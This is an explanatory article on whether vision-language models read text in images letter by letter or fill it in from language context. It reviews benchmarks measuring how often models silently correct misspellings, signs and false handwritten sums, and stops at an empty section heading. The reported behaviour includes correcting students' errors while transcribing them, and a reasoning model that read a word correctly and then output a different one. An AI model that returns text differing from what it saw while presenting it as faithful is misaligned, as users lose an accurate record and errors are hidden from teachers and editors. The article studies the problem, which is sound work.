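# How multimodal language models read text in images: letter by letter or by context

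## From an image of text to words

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes both images and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to transcribe scanned contracts, photographed receipts, street signs and old newspapers. Programs for optical character recognition (OCR) used to do this work. OCR converts text in an image into characters that a computer can store and search.

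A VLM can identify a word from the shapes of the letters on the page or from knowledge of the language, including which words exist and which would make sense at that spot. On clean, ordinary text both give the same answer, so a correct transcription doesn't show which one the model used. They give different answers when the page contains a misspelling, a serial number, a rare surname or a smudge. A model that relies on knowledge of the language may then write a sensible word that isn't on the page. Such an error is hard to catch because the result looks like good text. Search systems and document agents have nothing to check it against, since they receive only the transcript, as Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) point out in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*.

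### From pixels to visual tokens

Suppose a page scanned at 150 dots per inch contains the word "problem" in 10-point type. Most current VLMs process it with a vision encoder, then a projector, then a language model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical case, the open Qwen3-VL family. The encoder cuts the page image into small square patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. In this family a patch is 16 pixels on a side, so at this type size it holds up to two letters, and its edge often cuts through one of them. The patch vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers, which add information from the rest of the image to each vector. Finally, the projector, a small network, merges each block of 2×2 patch vectors into a visual token, a single vector of the size the language model expects.

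One visual token covers 32×32 pixels of the page. Rangapur and colleagues estimate that this area holds three to four characters of 10-point type at 150 dots per inch, or about twenty characters of 4-point type. The word "problem" in 10-point type therefore takes up two or three tokens, and the grid may split a letter, such as the "b", between two of them. Other models divide the page differently. According to *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that read long texts as images, an image of 896×896 pixels becomes 784 visual tokens in Qwen3-VL and 1,024 in its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 averages the 4,096 patches of an image that size into 256 tokens. Each token then covers 56×56 pixels.

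A visual token reflects the surroundings of its square as well as the square itself. The AllSpark Team's *ResVision* (2026) reports an experiment on 50 images with the encoder of a newer Qwen model. The team picked a 32×32-pixel square and cropped the image more and more tightly around it, so that the square stayed identical while its surroundings shrank. Cropping did not change the square's vectors after the encoder's first step, but it had changed them a great deal by the end of the encoder. When the crop was an eighth of the original width, the similarity between the new token and the original was 0.389, on a scale where identical tokens score 1 and unrelated tokens score 0.264. The images came from a general vision benchmark and not from documents, but the surroundings of a word can probably also affect how the encoder represents it, before the language model receives anything.

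The encoder also loses fine detail, though it is harder to say how much this matters for reading. *ResVision* tried to reconstruct the pixels of each square from its final token with a linear formula, which worked only for patterns that repeat at intervals of about 42 pixels or more. The strokes of a 10-point "m" are a few pixels apart, too close for this method to recover. VLMs still read ordinary print well, so a token can evidently encode that a letter is an "m" without preserving its pixels.

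Rangapur and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier, to name the character at a given position from the encoder's vectors. The probe named 82% of characters correctly when the page had 3,796 image tokens, 40% with 1,024 tokens, and 11% with 144, barely above the roughly 9% expected by chance. Accuracy on letters also fell from 56% before the projector to 41% after it. These figures measure how easily a classifier can pick out a character at each stage, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the information is gone. The finished model does much better than these scores suggest, passing 92.3% of one benchmark's tests on long passages of tiny text at about 1,240 tokens per page.

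The probe and the benchmark measure different things, so the gap between 40% and 92.3% is only suggestive. The gap may exist because the language model extracts more from the visual tokens than a small classifier can, or because it fills in text that is likely in English.

### Writing the transcript

The language model receives the visual tokens and the prompt ("Transcribe this page") as one sequence, and continues it one token at a time. A text token is usually a subword: a frequent word tends to be a single token, while a rare one takes several. Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, give the standard formula, which in words is

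p(next token | image, prompt, text so far).

The model computes this probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one (often the most probable), appends it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tokens picked at each step. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains this for language models in general.

Everything to the right of the bar affects every step. A model that has just written "We have a serious" is more likely to write "problem" next, whatever the image shows. This tendency comes from the model's language prior, the probability it gives to a piece of text before taking the image into account.

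Suppose a typesetter swapped two letters in "problem" and printed "prbolem". The model can write the correct word as one token, but the misprint almost certainly has no token of its own, so the model has to assemble it from fragments, such as "pr", "bol" and "em" (the split varies from model to model). At each fragment, the evidence from the image has to outweigh the model's tendency to produce a more familiar continuation.

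No step in this process has to identify individual letters. The encoder and projector output vectors, and the language model outputs subwords. Training scores only the finished tokens, so a correct "problem" gets the same score whether the model recognized the word from its strokes or inferred it from the sentence. Training therefore allows the model to use letters but doesn't require it to. The probes show that letter identity is available in the visual tokens, at least when the image is large enough, but researchers have to measure whether and how the language model's own layers use it.

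The prior comes mostly from text. Liu and colleagues note that these models are pretrained mainly on coherent writing, and suggest that this may lead a model to see words in meaningless strings. A VLM specialised for OCR still has this prior. *LightOnOCR* (2026) presents a one-billion-parameter model that only transcribes, so it needs no prompt. It has the same three parts, and its decoder (the language model that writes the output) starts out as Qwen3, an ordinary pretrained language model.

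Training on transcription could even strengthen the prior. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes 30 million OCR samples labelled by other models, without human annotators. If a labelling model corrected misspellings, the model trained on its labels would learn to do the same.

### Traditional OCR has a prior too

Traditional OCR outputs text as a sequence of characters. Older engines find connected blobs of ink, classify each as a character, and split those they cannot classify with confidence. Newer engines run a neural network along the line of text to produce the characters. Tesseract, the best-known open-source OCR program, added an engine of the newer kind in version 4.0. It uses an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which carries information from one position in a sequence to the next. In both designs, "prbolem" and "problem" are seven characters each, so the output format does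 not make the misspelling harder to produce.

OCR programs such as Tesseract use prior knowledge of language, although people often say they simply report what is on the page. Selecting a language in Tesseract also selects a character set and a dictionary for it. When the older engine searches for the best way to cut a word into characters, it combines the classifier's results with a language model.

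An LSTM trained only to recognise text can also learn a model of the language, which acts as an unintended prior. *Implicit Language Model in LSTM for OCR* (2018) examines this effect and gives three reasons to expect it: an LSTM has no fixed limit on how much context it can use, it can learn letter sequences when trained to, and knowing the language lowers its error on the OCR task.

Traditional OCR therefore has a prior, but a weak one. A word list and some knowledge of letter sequences can favour "problem" over "prbolem", but they don't take into account that "We have a serious" calls for a noun, or that the page is from a brake manual. A VLM has a full language model that can use this context. An engineer can replace or leave out the dictionary in traditional OCR because it is a separate component, whereas a VLM's prior is in the same weights that process the image. Any prior helps only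 when the page resembles the text the prior was built from, so general English is a poor guide to cheques and medical prescriptions.

### Two ways of reading, three kinds of context

In letter-level reading, the model's output depends only on the visible shape of each character, whether or not the result is a word. In word-in-context reading, the output also depends on which words exist and which of them fit the surrounding text. These are two ends of a scale, and the same model can be near the letter-level end when it reads a large, clear serial number and much closer to the other end when it reads a blurred word in a familiar phrase. The wording of the task may also change how much the model relies on context.

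"Context" is a loose word here, and it covers at least three things:

- Letter patterns within the word. English has many words with "prob" in them and hardly any with "prbo", so "prbolem" looks doubtful even on an otherwise empty page.
- The sentence. "A serious ___ with the brakes" suggests "problem" even if the word itself is a blot.
- The page. A surname that stands clearly in the heading helps with the same surname in a blurred footnote, and a page in Dutch makes Dutch words likelier.

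Experiments remove different combinations of contextual cues. Random letters provide neither familiar letter patterns nor a sentence. An absurd sentence of real words keeps the letter patterns, but its meaning doesn't help predict the words. A pronounceable invented name also has familiar letter patterns but isn't in any dictionary. If a model misreads random letters, the cause may be the lack of familiar letter patterns, the lack of a sentence, or both, and one result isn't enough to determine which.

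### Weighing the image against the prior

A simple rule describes how the two sources ought to combine. Take two candidate readings, A and B, of one printed word. Bayes' rule gives

odds of A over B = [p(image | A) ÷ p(image | B)] × [p(A | context) ÷ p(B | context)].

The first bracket is the ratio of how well A explains the ink in the image to how well B does. The second is the ratio of their prior probabilities. The rule assumes that the surrounding text affects which word the printer set but not how that word looks in ink.

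The table works this out for a page on which the printed form is "prbolem". All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Image favours "prbolem" by | Prior favours "problem" by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft image | 200 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 | "problem" wins, 50 to 1 |
| Sharp image | 1,000,000 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 | "prbolem" wins, 100 to 1 |
| Soft image, on a page about typing errors | 200 to 1 | 10 to 1 | "prbolem" wins, 20 to 1 |

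In the first row, the model replaces the altered form printed on the page with the usual word. This is called rewriting. Its opposite is faithful transcription, output that matches the characters shown, including misspellings. The image evidence in that row favoured the printed form 200 to 1, but the prior for the usual word outweighed it. A rewrite alone therefore does not show that the model failed to see the letters. Weak image evidence and a strong prior produce the same output, so an experimenter who wants to separate them has to vary one while holding the other constant.

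Rewriting can be reasonable. If the invented prior matched real documents, a reader who chose "problem" from that blurry image would be right 50 times out of 51. That choice is a mistake when the image is sharp enough to show which characters are there, or when the user wants the exact characters, as an editor of historical letters does.

The rule describes behaviour and is not known to match the computation inside the network, which outputs a probability for the next token without listing two candidates or multiplying two ratios. A trained network may also give the prior more weight than the rule allows, in which case it will rewrite some text that is sharp enough that it should be copied. Experiments are needed to measure how often real models do this.

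### How people recognise words

Psychologists have asked a similar question about human readers since the 1880s. Guessing makes it hard to test, because someone who sees "WOR" in a brief flash can supply a last letter from knowledge of English. *Processes in Word Recognition* (Wheeler, 1970) describes a test that Reicher devised in the late 1960s to get around this problem. A word, a single letter or a nonsense string appears briefly, a mask covers it, and the participant chooses between two letters for one position. After WORD, the choice might be between D and K. Since WORK is also a word, knowing English doesn't help. People still chose correctly about 8% more often with words than with single letters or nonsense strings, a result known as the word superiority effect. Wheeler then tested five explanations, including that people guess the more common word, using sets such as READ, HEAD,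 ROAD, REND and REAL. The advantage of words over single letters was about 10%, and none of the five explanations accounted for it.

Later work suggests that the effect depends less on whole words than it first seemed. *Letters, Words, Sentences, and Reading* (Grainger, 2024) reviews comparisons in which people identify the B in TABLE, in the invented word PABLE and in the jumble PFBGT. TABLE has a small advantage over PABLE, and PABLE has a much larger one over PFBGT, so most of the benefit comes from familiar letter patterns. The advantage over single letters disappears when the masking conditions are comparable. On some trials, people shown PABLE apparently see TABLE, which is the closest that human readers in these experiments come to rewriting the text.

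Readers also tolerate some changes in letter order. Briefly seeing "jugde" speeds up recognition of "judge", but seeing "jupfe" does not. A 2003 chain email exaggerated this into the claim that people read each word as a whole, and credited it to Cambridge research that never took place. The surrounding sentence also helps people recognize words. After seeing four words for 200 milliseconds, people report "dog" more accurately from "the dog can fly" than from "fly dog the can".

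Readers still need letters, even when context helps them. According to Grainger, overwhelming evidence shows that people recognise words in alphabetic scripts through their component letters. Measurements of visual efficiency show that people can't read a word unless they can identify its letters separately, even when it can only be one of the five most common three-letter words. In *Parts, Wholes, and Context in Reading*, Pelli and Tillman (2007) had 11 people read a murder mystery after replacing letters with lookalikes, alternating capitals and small letters to destroy word shape, or shuffling the word order, in every combination. Letters accounted for 62% of reading speed, word shape for 16% and sentence context for 22%. The comparison with VLMs is limited because these experiments measure speed, or accuracy after a brief flash, while a VLM's transcript is neither timed nor based on a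 brief glimpse. But they do show that context can strongly affect reading that still depends on letters, so a context effect in a VLM would not prove that it ignores them.

### Measuring errors

Most studies of transcription score the output by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The character error rate (CER) divides that number by the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate (WER) does the same with whole words. Edit-distance similarity is usually calculated by dividing the edit distance by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1 rather than 0.

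Suppose a page has "The prbolem is old" and the model writes "The problem is old". The printed line has 18 characters, spaces included, and four words. Two characters differ, so the CER is 2/18, or about 11%. One word differs, so the WER is 1/4, or 25%. The similarity is 1 − 2/18, about 0.89. (Some tools count a swap of neighbouring letters as a single edit, which would halve the CER.)

The same mistake barely affects the CER of a full page. If it is the only error among 3,000 characters, the CER is 0.07%, so a model that rewrites every misspelling can still rank near the top. If the person who prepared the reference text corrected its spelling, a faithful copy is scored as an error and the rewrite as correct. A study of rewriting therefore needs a reference that keeps the misspellings and a separate count of how many altered words the model returned as printed.

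## Do models copy or correct clearly printed misspellings?

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues at Amazon (2026) built FaithC4, a benchmark whose reference text keeps the misspellings. They altered some of the words in ordinary web text, turned the result into page images and scored each transcript against the altered text. FaithC4 has 1,455 single pages, with 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. An English page has about 600 words in small but clean 9-point type.

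Each page has an unaltered version and up to three altered ones:

- Scrambling reorders the letters inside a word and usually leaves the first and last in place, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd".
- Random substitution replaces every letter, giving something like "xkpmewqi".
- Look-alike substitution swaps letters for others of a similar shape, giving "stsndord".

The team altered only words of four or more letters and changed about 5% of the characters on the page in each altered version. Replacing a word with a random string changes all of its letters, so it uses more of that 5% than scrambling the word does. On English pages, the team therefore altered 4.1% of words in the random version, 7.3% in the scrambled version and 7.7% in the look-alike version. Chinese has no spaces between words, so on Chinese pages the team altered blocks of four characters and left out scrambling.

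The team tested eight general VLMs, five OCR-specialised VLMs and two traditional OCR programs, Tesseract and docTR. They asked the general models to extract all the text, without warning them about odd spellings.

### Losses on English pages

All 15 systems read the unaltered English pages well, with WERs between 0.14% and 3.04%. The table shows how many percentage points the altered spellings added to the WER. The medians are calculated from the figures for each system.

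| System type | Scrambled | Look-alike | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional OCR (2) | 0.12 to 0.17 | 0.45 to 0.72 | 0.11 to 0.20 |
| OCR-specialised VLMs (5) | 0.61 to 3.42 (median 2.47) | 0.84 to 2.48 (median 1.39) | 0.10 to 0.76 (median 0.53) |
| General VLMs (8) | 0.13 to 6.90 (median 2.37) | 0.23 to 6.77 (median 2.11) | −0.01 to 3.21 (median 0.80) |

Lee and colleagues conclude that traditional OCR is the most robust, general VLMs the least, and OCR-specialised VLMs in between. The English figures support putting traditional OCR first, but the two kinds of VLM overlap so much that their order is doubtful. MinerU2.5-Pro, an OCR-specialised model, lost at most 0.84 points, close to Tesseract's loss. olmOCR-2-7B, also OCR-specialised, lost 3.42 points to scrambling, which is more than six of the eight general models lost.

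Small gaps between systems also mean little, because the paper reports different results for the same model in two comparisons. For Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, scrambling added 2.29 points in the main comparison but 1.48 in a comparison of model sizes. For its predecessor, Qwen3-VL-4B, scrambling added 3.31 points in the main comparison and 2.04 in the other.

Scrambles and look-alikes raised WER more than random strings did in 14 of the 15 systems. This is partly due to the design, since the random version has fewer altered words and WER counts whole words. For Qwen3.5-4B, scrambling raised WER 2.8 times as much as random substitution, or 1.6 times as much after dividing each increase by the share of words altered. With the same adjustment, scrambles still raised WER more than random strings for every VLM except Gemini-2.5-Flash, but less for Tesseract and docTR.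 A preference for real words would produce this contrast, because a scramble is close to a real word and a random string isn't.

Results from look-alike substitutions are harder to interpret. The paper describes its altered text as fully legible, but it also says that some substitutions, such as "rn" for "m", are indistinguishable at normal reading sizes. A model that writes "m" for "rn" may have misread the text rather than corrected it.

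### Chinese and Korean

Lee and colleagues report the same ordering of system types in all three languages, but the Chinese and Korean figures don't show it clearly. On Chinese pages, measured by character error rate, Qwen3-VL-4B did very slightly better on altered text than on clean text, while Tesseract lost 0.32 points when characters were replaced with look-alikes and 0.70 when they were replaced with random ones. LightOnOCR-2-1B, an OCR-specialised model and one of the steadiest in English, lost 2.30 and 3.46 points. The effects of the two kinds of change differed by less than half a point in 9 of 14 systems, as one might expect, since both replace a common character with another valid one.

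In Korean, random substitution hurt Tesseract more than any other system, adding 3.59 points to its error rate. But Tesseract got 40% of Korean words wrong even on the unaltered pages, and docTR does not support Korean, so traditional OCR is a poor baseline for this language. Most models lost more points in Korean than in English. For example, GPT-5.4-mini lost an average of 4.18 points in Korean and 1.50 in English.

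The scores also leave out pages on which a model failed completely, for example by repeating a phrase endlessly. This matters most for Gemma4-E2B, a small Google model, whose Chinese score is based on 255 of the 500 pages. Models failed this way about as often on clean pages as on altered ones, so leaving these pages out probably doesn't hide a particular difficulty with misspellings.

*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the gap extends beyond English. The researchers altered characters in printed Ancient Greek and Arabic editions. In both languages, all five VLMs moved further from the displayed text than either traditional system did.

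### How many misspellings did the models correct?

WER counts both corrected spellings and garbled copies as errors, so Lee and colleagues sorted the errors on scrambled English words into four groups: rewrites, "close" outputs within two edits of the printed form, looser matches and unrelated words.

Rewrites made up 58.6% of olmOCR-2-7B's errors, 27.4% of Qwen3.5-4B's, and none of those from Tesseract, docTR or Google's Gemini-3-Flash. These figures must be shares of errors, although the paper's text describes some of them as shares of all altered words, which would mean that Qwen3.5-4B rewrites more than a quarter of the misspellings it meets. The four groups add up to 100% without counting any words that the model copied correctly. Tesseract's percentages also fit a total of 141 errors, close to what its error rate of 0.69% would give on the benchmark's roughly 21,900 scrambled words.

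Multiplying the share by the error rate gives the proportion of scrambled words that each system corrected:

| System | Errors on scrambled words | Rewrites as a share of those errors | Scrambled words rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.4% | 4.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.6% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31.3% | 1.2% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | 1.96% | 53.7% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27.4% | 0.8% |
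| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 24.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |

By these figures, the models copied nearly all the misspellings. When they made errors, most models produced a near miss more often than the correctly spelled word. These near misses, labelled "close", made up 52% of Qwen3.5-4B's errors and 63% of GPT-5.4-mini's. The main exceptions were the OCR-specialised models olmOCR and LightOnOCR, which produced the correctly spelled word in more than half of their errors.

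The same model can correct some real misspellings and copy others. In *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of Uruguayan archives, *Qwen 3.6* corrected the Spanish misspelling "avejas" (for "abejas", bees) but kept "permamentes".

### Errors on words nobody changed

The figures in the second column of that table may be far too low. Lee and colleagues also counted errors on the words they had left alone, and those errors rose too. For Qwen3.5-4B, the error rate was 0.35% on clean pages. On pages with scrambled words, it was 3.00% for those words and 2.18% for the rest. Since 7.3% of words were scrambled, the counts for 10,000 words of text are as follows.

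| | Words | Errors at the clean-page rate | Errors on scrambled pages | Added errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled words | 730 | 3 | 22 | 19 |
| Other words | 9,270 | 32 | 202 | 170 |
| All words | 10,000 | 35 | 224 | 189 |

About 90% of the added errors fall on unaltered words. Only 6 of the 189 added errors (3%) are rewrites of a scrambled word. The corresponding share for olmOCR is 6%, the highest of any system. If the counts are right, correcting misspellings explains very little of the loss in accuracy, and the increase in word error rate (WER) is a poor measure of rewriting.

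Lee and colleagues take the counts at face value and conclude that altered words cause errors elsewhere on the page. In Qwen3-VL-4B, errors on unaltered words rose to 7.3 times the clean-page rate. Models that rewrote more also tended to make more of these errors, which suggests to the team that the rewriting and the errors have the same cause.

A run of strange fragments in the transcript so far might disturb what the model writes next. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2026) also found, in *PAR*, that VLMs rely less on the image as their output gets longer. But that would affect clean pages too, and the altered pages are about the same length.

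The results for docTR suggest instead that the scoring may have assigned some errors to the wrong words. docTR locates each word and reads it from its own small crop of the page, so a misspelled neighbour should hardly matter. Yet its errors on unaltered words rose from 0.57% on clean pages to 0.98% on look-alike pages. About 85% of its added errors fell on unaltered words, almost the same as the 88% for Qwen3.5-4B on those pages. Such similar proportions would be odd for two such different systems, but scoring mistakes could explain them.

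To decide whether an error belongs to an altered word, a scoring program has to align the transcript, the reference text and the list of altered words. A small mistake can misalign them. For example, the team's scoring removes special characters. If a free-standing dash is removed from the text but still counts as a word in the list, every later label will be off by one word, and errors on misspellings will be attributed to neighbouring words. This explanation is a guess, and misalignment could also happen in other ways.

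Another result in the paper is consistent with the same suspicion. The team highlighted one word on each page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read only that word. The model failed to return 30.8% of scrambled words exactly as printed, compared with 3.6% of unaltered words. When it transcribed full pages, its error rate on scrambled words was 3.95%. The tasks differ, but the wording of the question seems unlikely to explain all of a nearly eightfold gap.

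If every added error belonged to a scrambled word, Qwen3.5-4B would have got about 26% of scrambled words wrong, not 3%. Assuming the same mix of error types, it would have rewritten about 7% of them, not 0.8%. The corresponding range for Qwen3-VL-4B is 1.2% to 11%, and it rewrote 4.9% in the single-word test. A few percent is a reasonable estimate of how many scrambled words these small open models rewrite, but the page-level figures can't confirm this. The overall increases in WER don't depend on the word labels. Checking those labels by hand on a few dozen pages would show how many of the added errors belong to scrambled words.

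### Which changes do models undo?

How often a model restores the original spelling depends heavily on the kind of misspelling. The clearest figures come from an earlier paper by Lee, Mohta and colleagues, also called *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, which used 1,706 research papers and software documents from arXiv and GitHub. The alterations were of the same three kinds but heavier, with 167 of the 1,361 words altered in an average arXiv document.

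Lee and colleagues scored seven systems on character similarity, based on edit distance, and on F1, which measures how well the words in the transcript match those in the reference. On arXiv pages with look-alikes, Qwen3-VL-235B lost 3.1 points of character similarity and 12.4 points of F1. They attribute the gap to rewriting, since a corrected word keeps most of its characters but counts as a wrong word. However, an ordinary one-letter misreading has the same effect. The gap shows that the errors were small, but distinguishing corrections from misreadings requires examining the errors themselves.

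The next table gives the share of errors on altered words in which the system returned the original word, for the arXiv pages.

| System | Look-alike | Scrambled | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.2% | 69.0% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.4% | 54.1% | 0.4% |
| GLM-OCR | 66.3% | 25.0% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 37.9% | 44.9% | 0.1% |
| Tesseract | 14.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Of the six VLMs, all but DeepSeek-OCR-2 restored look-alikes more often than scrambles. The models almost never restored random strings, because a string like "xkpmewqi" gives no clue to the original word. The surrounding sentence could still suggest that word, so the near-zero figures also show that these models seldom replace a clearly printed string with a word that fits the sentence unless the string resembles the word.

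Tesseract restored none of the scrambles on these pages, yet 15% of its errors on look-alikes matched the original word. If "o" has replaced "a" on the page, a program that confuses the two letters will sometimes restore the original by accident. Some of the VLMs' 38% to 80% must come from the same kind of confusion. Scrambles are better evidence of a language prior, since misreading letter shapes will rarely put several letters back in order.

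Random strings still caused errors, even though the models didn't turn them into the original words. In FaithC4 they added 1.33 points to Qwen3-VL-4B's WER and 3.21 to InternVL3.5-4B's. To see whether this matters in practice, Lee and colleagues used 150 product-compliance documents containing Amazon product codes, which are strings of ten letters and digits. When five VLMs looked for the codes directly in the page images, their F1 scores ranged from 35% for Qwen3-VL-4B to 94% for Qwen3.5-4B, with a median of 69%. The median rose to 93% when an OCR system transcribed the page first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the codes out of the text. The second method also used a much stronger language model to find the codes, so the comparison doesn't test reading alone.

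### One odd word on a clean page

Some of the same models score far worse on another benchmark, CHAOS-Bench, which *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) introduced alongside a small OCR-specialised VLM. It uses 500 pages from academic papers. In two or three words per page, a single character was changed to make the word meaningless. The score is the share of these altered words that appear in the transcript as printed.

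*Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on it before any further training. Qwen3.5-2B preserved 4.0% of the altered words and Qwen3-VL-2B preserved 2.4%. In the Amazon team's comparison of model sizes, scrambles and look-alikes raised the same two models' WER by 0.97 to 1.27 points. Even if all the added errors fell on altered words, the models must have preserved roughly 83% to 87% of these words.

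So the same model keeps more than four in five misspellings on one benchmark and fewer than one in twenty on another. Several differences could contribute:

- Skipped text counts as a failure in CHAOS-Bench. This may matter for Qwen3-VL-2B, which scored only 46 out of 100 on a general test of document parsing. Qwen3.5-2B scored 80 on that test and still preserved hardly any altered words.
- A one-letter change leaves the word closer to its usual form than most scrambles do, so the prior has an easier target.
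- A FaithC4 page has about 44 scrambled words. Once a model has copied several of them, the text so far suggests that more strange words are likely. In CHAOS-Bench nearly all of the preceding text is normal academic prose, which makes a misspelling more surprising.

The last difference is the most interesting because it would mean that FaithC4 underestimates rewriting on ordinary documents, which have few typos. A simple test would vary the number of other misspellings while keeping the altered word and the page layout the same.

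The CHAOS-Bench score doesn't distinguish corrections from misreadings, so some of the failures may have nothing to do with the language prior. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) presents a document model that beat HunyuanOCR-1.5 on the benchmark by 3.7 points. In a smaller version of the model, also training the vision encoder to reconstruct images raised the score by 2.6 points. Only the encoder's training changed, so some failures seem to happen because fine detail never reaches the language model.

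A third benchmark, GlitchText, falls between the two. Yao and colleagues built it by planting errors in familiar passages, which appear on plain backgrounds. Wang and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-2B corrected 14.9% of the errors and Qwen3-VL-2B corrected 8.3%, averaged over Chinese and English. A model may have seen a familiar passage many times in training, so it should have an especially strong prior for the usual wording. Correction rates differ across benchmarks, so no single number describes how often a model rewrites.

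### Does a stronger language prior mean more rewriting?

Lee and colleagues explain their ordering of system types by the strength of the language prior, which they say is almost absent in traditional OCR, stronger in OCR-specialised VLMs and strongest in general VLMs. They inferred these strengths from the type of system and didn't measure them.

Gemini-3-Flash doesn't fit this explanation. It is a general model that very likely predicts English at least as well as an open model with four billion parameters. Yet the altered spellings added at most 0.23 points to its English WER, less than look-alikes added for Tesseract or docTR, and none of its roughly 120 errors on scrambled words was a rewrite. Qwen3.5-4B had the same per-word error rate on clean pages (0.35%), so skill at ordinary OCR doesn't explain the difference either.

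Model size is another rough test, since larger language models generally predict text better. The Qwen3.5 family shows no steady trend. Scrambling added 1.80 points at 0.8 billion parameters, 0.97 at 2 billion, 1.48 at 4 billion, 1.64 at 9 billion and 1.44 at 27 billion. In the earlier study, scrambling lowered F1 by 6.5 points for Qwen3-VL-235B and 11.4 points for Qwen3-VL-4B, but a larger share of the bigger model's errors were restorations. A bigger model may read the letters better and also be more likely to choose a real word when it fails.

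These results fit the previous section's weighing rule, in which sharp image evidence can outweigh a strong prior, better than a rule based on priors alone. Gemini-3-Flash might have a better vision encoder, or its training might have rewarded exact copying. FaithC4 can't distinguish between these explanations.

Nor is Gemini-3-Flash immune in other conditions. Its average loss on FaithC4 was 1.61 points in Korean, compared with 0.12 in English. It also rewrites misspelled signs, as Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, found with a benchmark called SceneFaith. They used an image generator to make 781 pictures in which the scene suggests the correct spelling, such as a sign reading "dolphiin" beside a dolphin. A red outline marked the text, and the prompt told the model to return only that text. Here the rates are shares of all the signs, not shares of errors:

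| Model | Copied as printed | Rewritten | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.8% | 9.0% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.4% | 11.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0% | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.1% | 19.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.4% | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct | 61.0% | 27.5% | 11.5% |
| InternVL3-38B | 32.3% | 58.5% | 9.2% |

All 15 models in the study rewrote some signs. The pictures are deliberately difficult, so the rewrite rates don't predict errors on ordinary signs. They do show that a model with no detected rewrites on one test can have many on another.

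The scene accounted for much of the effect. When Cheng and colleagues covered everything outside the outline in grey, leaving the pixels of the word unchanged, rewriting fell from 29.6% to 11.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 9.0% to 2.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The remaining rewrites happened with no dolphin visible, so the letters of the misspelled word were enough to suggest the usual one.

In SceneFaith, the strength of the prior does seem to help predict which words a model will rewrite, even though it doesn't predict which models will rewrite most. SceneFaith used a small text-only language model to measure how much likelier the usual spelling was than the printed one. On average, the VLMs rewrote 20.5% of words in the fifth of images with the smallest difference and 38.0% in the fifth with the largest. The correlation is weak (0.255), and a text-only model is only a stand-in for each VLM's own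 prior.

Longer words were also rewritten more often, with the rate rising from 14.3% when the usual form had four or five characters to 45.0% when it had ten or more. The Amazon team's single-word test gave the opposite result, with no rewrites of scrambled words of eight letters or more. The results probably differ because one wrong letter leaves a long word almost intact, while scrambling a long word puts more of its letters out of place.

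Some models also rewrite more when they reason before answering. The "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B rewrote 37.9% of signs, compared with 19.5% for the ordinary version. The gap was similar at 32 billion parameters but absent at 235 billion. In one case, the ordinary version copied "uher" correctly. The Thinking version also read the letters correctly, repeating "uher" in its written reasoning, but then questioned it and answered "usher".

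### False sums and the models of late 2026

The most recent models tested still make this kind of correction, though rarely. In *DiploMat*, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026) used handwritten arithmetic instead of spelling. They assembled false equations such as 37 × 9 = 533 from recorded pen strokes, so they knew exactly which digits were on the page. A transcript that gives the correct product, 333, counts as a repair.

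A model that often mistakes 5 for a look-alike 3 will sometimes restore 333 by accident, without doing any arithmetic. To account for this, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama measured how often each model confused each pair of digits in images where a meaningless triangle replaced the operator. They used these rates to calculate how many restorations to expect by chance.

In the main test, on 300 false equations, nine of ten open VLMs made clearly more than twice the expected number of repairs. The three commercial models each read the equations three times, for 900 readings:

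| Model | Repairs | Expected from misreading | Share of readings repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 31 | 4.0 | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 1.6 | 1.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 2.9 | 1.1% |

GPT-6.1 Sol made too few errors of any kind for the test to show whether its excess was real. The result for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from an analysis that the researchers added after the main test.

The researchers also asked different questions about the same images. The open models read a digit as written when they had to name only that digit, but all ten sometimes changed it to make the sum correct when they had to transcribe the whole equation. Since the models could identify the digit from the image, misreading it can't fully explain the changes. The image still played a part, because the models corrected at most 0.7% of the same equations when they received them as typed text.

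Teachers who use VLMs to grade homework face the same problem with real mistakes. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten text and formulas, includes cases in which models corrected students' errors while transcribing them, which would hide those errors from the teacher.

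## Reading random letters and absurd sentences

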